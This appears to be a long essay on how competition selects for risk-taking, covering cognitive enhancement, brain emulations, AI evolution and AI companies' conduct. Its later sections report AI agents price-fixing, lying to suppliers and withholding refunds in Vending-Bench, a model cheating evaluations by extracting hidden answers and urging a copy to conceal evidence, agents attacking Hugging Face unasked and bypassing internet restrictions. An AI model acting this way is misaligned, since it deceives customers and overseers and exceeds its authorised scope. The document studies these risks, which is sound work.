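| 5% | 60% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 10% | 35% | 99% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% | 68% | 9% |
| 30% | 3% | 25% | 9% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 6% | 10% |

Once the failure rate passes about 24 per cent, all ten bold actors will probably fail, leaving a cautious actor to finish first. Gambling can still look attractive above that rate. At 30 per cent, bold actors finish at 29 on average, even if we count every failure as zero, because the rare survivor is so far ahead. A bold winner also becomes more likely as the number of bold actors grows. With 100 bold actors instead of ten, the chance that at least one survived a 30 per cent failure rate would be 94 per cent.

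High failure rates help cautious actors win, but they don't make those actors safer. Bold actors fail more often, which raises the chance that one of their failures harms everyone.

Shared discoveries help cautious actors more. Suppose cautious actors can copy each successful method one round later, without risk. If a bold actor survives, each cautious actor will have an ability of 512 when the bold one reaches 1,024, so the bold actor will have twice their ability instead of 165 times. Together, the 990 cautious actors would have more than 99 per cent of all ability. But few actors may want to risk making a discovery that everyone else can copy safely.

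Gains may also level off. If nobody can exceed six times their starting ability, bold actors reach the limit in three rounds and cautious ones in ten. The bold actors' lead is therefore temporary, and any who keep gambling after reaching the limit risk failure with nothing to gain.

A temporary lead could still be decisive. After three rounds under this limit, a bold survivor is about three and a half times as able as a cautious actor. If a threefold advantage were enough to stop everyone else from continuing, cautious actors would never reach the limit. Copying would prevent this only if it took a single round.

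### Drugs, genetic selection and brain emulation

How long a round takes depends on the kind of enhancement. A stimulant acts within hours, but its effect wears off, and a second dose does not build on the first as a second doubling does. Other people can usually take the same drug. Drugs therefore resemble the case where gains level off and discoveries spread, and their first users gain little lasting advantage.

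Genetic selection can compound, but slowly. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could choose the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence. Suppose that siblings' IQs have an SD of 11 points and that the score correlates with IQ among siblings at 0.2. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would average about 3 points more than one chosen at random. If a generation takes 25 years and every generation gains as much as the last, a family would gain about 14 points in a century. Rivals and governments would have decades to respond to each round, and the children would not have chosen the risk their parents took.

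Brain emulation would be much faster. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, the emulation's owner could copy it, change the copy and test the result as quickly as the hardware allowed, so ten rounds might take weeks instead of centuries.

An emulation could also save a backup before each change. In the invented example, a bold actor that failed would then lose one round instead of dropping out. All ten bold actors would normally survive, with a typical ability of about 512. But they would also take more gambles, 100 between them, and the chance of a general disaster would rise from 6 to nearly 10 per cent. Backups protect only the actor who takes the risk, and they remove the attrition that might have limited boldness.

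### Who would volunteer first

If an enhancement is dangerous, who tries it will partly depend on people's attitudes to risk. If only the most risk-tolerant 1 per cent of people accepted a new treatment, they would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in risk tolerance. That is more than three times as far as German legislators were above the public in 2011 or 2012. If risk tolerance and intelligence are unrelated, the volunteers' average intelligence before the treatment would be the same as the population's.

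Other motives would weaken this selection. People with a serious brain disease may volunteer because they have little to lose, and soldiers may volunteer under pressure. Someone who dislikes risk may still accept it for fear of falling behind, and then the treatment selects for ambition as well.

Rich and powerful people can also wait for others to test a treatment, then buy it once it is safe. The first volunteers keep their advantage only if the treatment stays scarce, or if their early gains help them develop the next one.

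### Whether ability would outrun morality

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if it made nobody less moral. More capable people would speed up science, which would put very destructive weapons within reach of more people. Killing a large number of people is much easier than saving the same number, so the harm done by a tiny minority could outweigh the good done by everyone else. They concluded that it was urgent to research ways of improving people's moral character, by biological means if necessary.

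The argument depends on rare individuals. Suppose that 1,000 people could make a weapon that kills millions, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance that someone uses one within ten years is about 10 per cent. If enhancement raises the number of capable people to 10,000, the chance rises to 63 per cent. Halving each person's chance of using the weapon would lower the total only to 39 per cent. To bring it back to 10 per cent, each person's chance would have to fall by nine-tenths.

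The people most in need of moral enhancement would probably be the least willing to accept it. Persson and Savulescu recognised this and suggested that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. But a government would then decide which moral outlook to impose, and its members would have reached power through the same selection processes as other rulers.

Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that moral enhancement will require great scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement might supply, so holding back cognitive enhancement could prevent moral enhancement. John Harris argued in 2011 that better reasoning is already one of the best means of moral improvement, because prejudice often rests on false beliefs. He also objected that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove the freedom that gives good conduct its value.

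These are good reasons not to stop cognitive enhancement altogether. Harris's point about false beliefs is a weaker response to the worry about a few dangerous people. Someone who understands that others will suffer, and does not care, is not making a mistake that better reasoning would correct.

Persson and Savulescu's argument also leaves out selection. In their account, ability rises across society while moral character stays the same. If bold people enhance themselves first and most often, the most able people would also be less cautious than average.

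### Competition among copied minds

Copying would allow selection even if nobody took dangerous gambles. Suppose that 1,000 people of equal ability become emulations. Ten are willing to have every version of themselves copied each month, while the others allow this only once a year. After a year, each of the ten has 4,096 versions and each of the others has two. The ten, originally 1 per cent of the group, then account for about 95 per cent of all the emulations.

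The economist Robin Hanson has studied such a world since the 1990s, most fully in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects competition to push emulations' wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on, because anyone who can earn slightly more than that can profitably be copied. He also expects most emulations to descend from fewer than a thousand people, chosen for being exceptionally productive and willing to live this way.

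Intelligence matters more in Hanson's prediction than in the example of the ten willing people. If hardware is scarce, an emulation that can't earn enough to pay for its hardware will stop running, however much it wants to multiply. Employers would select for ability, industriousness, and acceptance of being copied or switched off. A brilliant person who refused to be copied would have almost no influence on the resulting population.

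In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether such competition could remove things that people value. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard components until nobody in an advanced economy is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but give up play, humour and art because full-time work pays better. Bostrom presented both as possibilities, to argue against assuming that evolution will keep producing good results because it has produced some in the past.

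Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes might require a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government. Such a decision-maker could restrain competition that no competitor can leave without losing out. The character of whoever controlled the singleton would then be extremely important.

Carl Shulman considered competition between groups of copied brain emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Copies of one person share that person's values, so a copy might accept being deleted after finishing a task, knowing the others will carry on its work. A group of such copies would waste little effort on internal disputes and could outperform groups whose members insist on surviving. Shulman argued that competition would therefore favour such groups, which he called superorganisms.

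The members of a superorganism are selfless, but the group may be extremely ambitious, so selection could favour self-sacrifice and the pursuit of power at the same time. Shulman saw a danger that superorganisms would override human values, but also thought their reliability might help solve problems that require worldwide cooperation. Klein's remark that one AI can already be a collective applies the same idea to machines that did not begin as people.

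### Whether competition makes AI systems selfish

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection favours selfish AI systems. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies and governments adopt the most effective agents and let them make more and more decisions. An agent willing to deceive has more options than one that never does, so he expects the most successful agents to be deceptive and to seek power.

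Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets these three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders prevent aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich think selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

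They also point out that AI designs do not pass from parents to offspring as genes do. Developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes make large changes on purpose, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small, undirected changes.

Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious and that an army could do the same with AI. But even an army would want a weapon that obeys its owner. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that no government would benefit from an AI that turned against its makers.

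Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline with a poor safety record loses business. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

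Aviation is a favourable comparison because airline customers share the risk of a crash, whereas a company that buys a deceptive sales agent may profit from it while other people lose. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its developers understand much less about how it works. They reply that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes. But breeders could see whether a dog bit people, while a developer may not notice that an agent has lied.

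An intelligent agent might also work out what its developers were looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. This is a sound objection to a purely Darwinian account, but it is less reassuring about safety, as they recognise, because an agent could acquire an aim some other way and then conceal it.

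Hendrycks's prediction holds only if deceptive or power-seeking agents get better results, developers and customers miss or tolerate this conduct, the next systems inherit it, and no law or agreement stops the process. Boudry and Friederich's reply holds only if people keep control over which systems spread, recognise bad conduct when it occurs, and have more to lose than to gain from it. The two sides also use "selfish" differently. Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its cause, while Boudry and Friederich are mainly concerned with systems that pursue their own survival as a goal. Guided selection could produce selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense even in systems that don't have that goal.

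Both sides agree that systems which copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich compare them to feral farm animals. They expect self-improving AI to plan its own changes rather than evolve blindly. But planning does not prevent selection between systems. In the example of the 1,000 actors, the bold would still overtake the cautious even if every actor chose its gambles with great foresight.

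### Training AI to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests what happens when developers train language models only to beat competitors. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated readers, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the readers' comments.

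The trained models were tested on new material, and GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged how many of their messages were misleading or harmful. The next table gives results for the models whose training included readers' comments. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won against untrained version | Type of harmful content | Before training | After training |
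|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models, so harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, but the product description did not mention silicone.

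Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama produced about one more misleading pitch in every 300 sales pitches. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it takes its sales figures from two different training methods and its election figures from two different models. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deception by only 5.7 per cent.

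The gains seem to hold with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

It is less clear that deception caused the gains. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, while its sales pitches won only 50.1 per cent of contests. Training may have made the model generally less careful with facts. Training another copy on messages picked at random would help separate that effect from selection for winning.

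The experiment is consistent with both sides of the argument about breeding. People controlled every step, yet harmful content usually increased, because the simulated readers rewarded appeal and nobody penalised falsehood. Penalising false claims during training would test whether developers can remove the harm without losing the gains.

### AI agents that run a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The agents' main problem was incompetence. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, decided to close the business and then sent emergency emails about fees it was still paying.

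The later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. Each agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the main score is an average over five runs. In a separate competition called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can send one another messages, goods and money.

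By 2026 the agents were much more capable, and some had become ruthless. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, the business magazine Inc. reported. Claude also fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it did not pay.

Its successor Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), price-fixing was the only one of these behaviours that remained, and it was less frequent. The lower profits may not have come from its honesty, since Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, paid about twice as much for stock and often left its machine nearly empty. It did better on a setting that made it reason less, possibly because long reasoning filled its memory.

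Developers had apparently reduced the deception, as the comparison with breeding would predict, but the improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published less than two weeks later, reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it. In other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

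Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 in the test without competitors, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Although Anthropic described it as the least deceptive of its recent models, in the Arena in July it broke 11 agreements with other agents and came second with about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and won with about $7,400, while Kimi K3 broke 1 and made about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

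The agent that broke the most agreements therefore did not win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) describes an earlier example, in which GPT-5.5 reportedly won with honest tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. That account comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

These comparisons can't establish whether dishonesty raises earnings, because the models differ in skill as well as conduct. A better test would run the same model many times with and without a strict instruction to be honest. Vending-Bench also doesn't select for anything. Selection would begin if customers bought the agents with the highest balances, or if developers trained new agents on the strategies that earned those balances.

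The agents may also behave differently when they believe the consequences are real. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. When it refused to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. An agent deterred by punishment might be honest only when it expects someone to check. Misconduct has also occurred outside simulated businesses. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their authorised scope.

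### When cheating looks like ability

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that cheating could greatly change a model's apparent ability. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

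| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust, but the estimate is more than twenty times as high when cheating counts as success. A customer who looked only at completed tasks could mistake a model that cheats for a much more able one. If developers made the same mistake in training, they would select for cheating while believing they were selecting for ability.

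METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was easy to see. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its models closely and with not training them to make their written reasoning look acceptable, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. But OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR therefore warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

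OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

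## The conduct of the companies that lead in AI

A few executives at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already decide which AI systems to train, when to release them and when to stop. These decisions would matter most in a takeoff. Court testimony, company policies and public statements document some of them. Leaders who warned of disaster have built AI anyway, fought one another for control and dropped a promise to pause, but they have also halted training and held back a product. Incentives could explain much of this, so the leaders' conduct is weak evidence about their personalities.

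### How the most optimistic team decides

In a hypothetical example, five teams could each build an AI system that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Every team cares only about the common good and would go ahead only if it thought the chance was below 10 per cent. The teams don't know the true figure, and they estimate it at 8, 14, 19, 25 and 34 per cent. The average estimate is right, and four of the five teams hold back. But the team that estimated 8 per cent builds the system, so everyone faces a risk twice the limit that all five teams set.

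Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent estimates a project's value to the world with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The next table applies the model to a harmful project with a true value of −1, where errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

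| Teams able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that a majority favours acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

In a model where no team is selfish and the teams are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic, adding teams makes a harmful project more likely if each team decides alone, but less likely if they vote.

The curse selects for optimism about one project, which may not be a lasting trait. If errors are pure chance, the most optimistic of five teams will, on average, be no more optimistic than the others about the next project. If half the variance in estimates comes from a lasting disposition, the most optimistic team will average about 0.8 SD above the mean in that disposition.

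Agents who know that others face the same choice can protect against the curse by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of projects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of four agents should act only on an estimate above 1. Agents could also vote, but the result depends on who takes part, and people who judged a project harmful may never have developed the means to carry it out. If 20 groups considered the project in the table, about three would judge it worthwhile and prepare to build it. A vote among those three would be unanimous, even though the other 17 were opposed. A vote among today's leading AI companies could leave out opponents in the same way.

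Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their contemporaries have often brought progress. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues caution, however, that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. Even if unilateral action has usually turned out well, that record offers little reassurance about a project whose failure would be irreversible.

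### Why people who fear AI build it

Some leaders of AI companies think the danger is serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among AI's serious risks. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* notes that Elon Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. He founded the AI company xAI the same year.

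Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written in November, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on who builds it and how. He argues that a careful company can publish safety methods that others adopt, and can put pressure on rivals by attracting the best staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

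The unilateralist's curse assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas in this argument the value depends on who does. But the argument also explains how the curse could produce a field full of worried people. In the example of the five teams, suppose the team that put the danger at 8 per cent has already started. The team that put it at 25 per cent would have preferred that nobody build the system, but it may now join if it believes it can reduce the danger to 15 per cent.

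Entry would then select for teams that trust their own carefulness, rather than teams that think the danger is low. Any one team may be right that it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be. More teams can also make a race more dangerous, as in the AI race model. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem when he writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

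Some evidence suggests that good practices spread. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, says that company safety frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so we can't tell whether the company has reduced the risk overall. Amodei claims that others will go ahead regardless. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this claim amounts to a commitment to racing. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

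Whether founders who think this way are reckless depends mostly on whether they are right about their effect on others. Because the public has not agreed to the risk, a company is reckless in the sense used here if it increases that risk, but not if it actually reduces it.

Entry into AI plausibly filters for optimism or for confidence in one's own carefulness, but nobody has measured whether it does. Doing so would require finding people who could have founded an AI company but declined, then comparing their estimates of the danger and of their own carefulness with the founders'.

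### Contests for control at OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million. In 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company and disagreed about who would control it. In an e-mail that court filings later made public, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed terms could give him absolute control over extremely capable AI. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive.

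Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). In 2024 Musk sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of having "stolen a charity". He asked the court to remove both men and to award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

After a three-week trial in 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The decision was about a deadline, so it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose.

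Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about their concerns over Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* adds that a former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said he told different people opposite things. Altman testified that he was an honest person. OpenAI argued that Musk was suing to help xAI. Musk was not seeking the damages for himself, which is some evidence against a purely financial motive, but removing a competitor's leaders could still have helped his company.

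Trial evidence can mislead because lawyers choose the most damaging documents and many witnesses have fallen out with the person they describe. The 2017 e-mail is better evidence because it wasn't written for a jury. It shows that control of future AI was a source of conflict years before OpenAI had a successful product, but not why anyone wanted control. People may want it for its own sake or to keep it from someone they consider dangerous, and either motive would lead to the same conflict.

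The board's attempt to remove Altman is better evidence about how leaders keep power. In November 2023 the directors dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

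If the review is right, this was not a case of cautious directors trying to stop a reckless executive. But it shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a leader can be useless if the staff will follow the leader elsewhere. Many employees also had a financial stake in the company, so they may have acted out of self-interest as well as loyalty. A leader who keeps power this way needs allies, as one would expect from Anderson's research on disagreeable students.

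### Anthropic's dropped promise

In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

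Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind.

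That omission matters because, in the AI race model, danger is greatest when teams are close. Anthropic's reason follows the same logic. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

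The argument is coherent, but any company in a close race could use it to justify continuing. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up a promise before the promise became hard to keep, and keeping it then would have revealed the most about the company. The change added some accountability, since Anthropic must now publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and plans to have outsiders review them.

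Anthropic could still pause after dropping its promise to do so, but dropping it makes risk-taking easier in future and gives competitors less assurance that Anthropic would stop if they did.

### Pauses in training

Both companies did stop some work later in the year. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

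OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the pause covered all other training of the company's most capable models, and any testing or use that involved tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company soon afterwards shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

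These decisions probably cost the companies money and delayed their work, so they are better evidence of restraint than statements are. A company can evidently stop for a few weeks and remain a leader, which counts against the view that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Semafor attributes that view to the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

However, the pauses mostly followed embarrassing failures, when caution also served the companies' commercial interests. Customers may not want an agent that attacks strangers, and a company planning to go public has good reason to avoid a scandal. A long pause that let a competitor overtake the company would be much stronger evidence of caution.

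### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack in September when he called for companies to slow down in improving AI. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months, and argued that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

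Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. He also told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and the same article notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

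In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communications scholar Dave Karpf (2026) is sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone would let the leading company keep its lead, so it gives up less by calling for one than by slowing down alone. The proposal may still be sincere and sensible, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices.

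In November Amodei made a more specific offer. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. He called this a small first step and an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the step is far too small, and compares Amodei with a driver who slows from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a cliff. If AI needs six more generations to reach dangerous levels, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days, compared with the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

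Many employees want governments to make a slowdown possible. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, so some of the people worried about the race have considerable influence over it.

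### Checks from outside the companies

Anthropic has begun the first step of Amodei's plan. In October it gave six employees of METR, the evaluator that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

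These terms are stronger than METR's terms for testing OpenAI's model, under which OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

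Anthropic has given an NGO employee-level access and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But AI companies choose their own evaluators, whereas a government sends bank examiners and the bank can't replace them with friendlier ones. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may hesitate to criticise the company harshly.

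The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but commits them to less. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models, maintain an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

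A company could therefore sign the accord, choose a lenient auditor and face no penalty. The OpenAI board crisis also gives reason to doubt that a board committee could restrain a popular chief executive. Further measures may follow, because Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

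State laws are legally binding but mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Such laws make it easier to catch a company breaking its own rules, but they give outsiders little power to stop one whose rules are too weak.

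### What a few companies can show about selection

Six companies signed the accord. Even if their leaders took perfect personality tests, the results from such a small group could easily be misleading. Suppose we compared the six leaders' risk tolerance with that of the median technology founder. If power did not select for risk tolerance at all, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that at least five of the six were above the median. If selection had raised their average by one standard deviation, there would be only a 35 per cent chance that all six were above it.

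The companies are not independent cases either. Musk co-founded OpenAI before founding xAI, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. A few early friendships and quarrels may explain much of what the three companies have in common.

Public attention distorts the record as well. A lawsuit exposed arguments in OpenAI's private e-mails, while similar arguments at other companies may have stayed private. Amodei publishes long essays, so critics can compare his words with his company's conduct more easily than they can for a leader who writes little.

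A few cases can still disprove a general claim, and these show that people who fear AI may build it, that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last, and that a leading company can interrupt its own training. But the same companies have both taken risks and shown restraint within a single year, so their circumstances influence what they do. We would learn most about character from a company that held back while a less careful competitor was about to overtake it.

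## Concentrated control and the safety of a fast takeoff

Rivals affect how much risk each AI company takes, and a fast takeoff could leave one company or government without rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country caught up after one month to five years. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it within weeks, a lead of a few months would let one project finish that transition before the next project started it.

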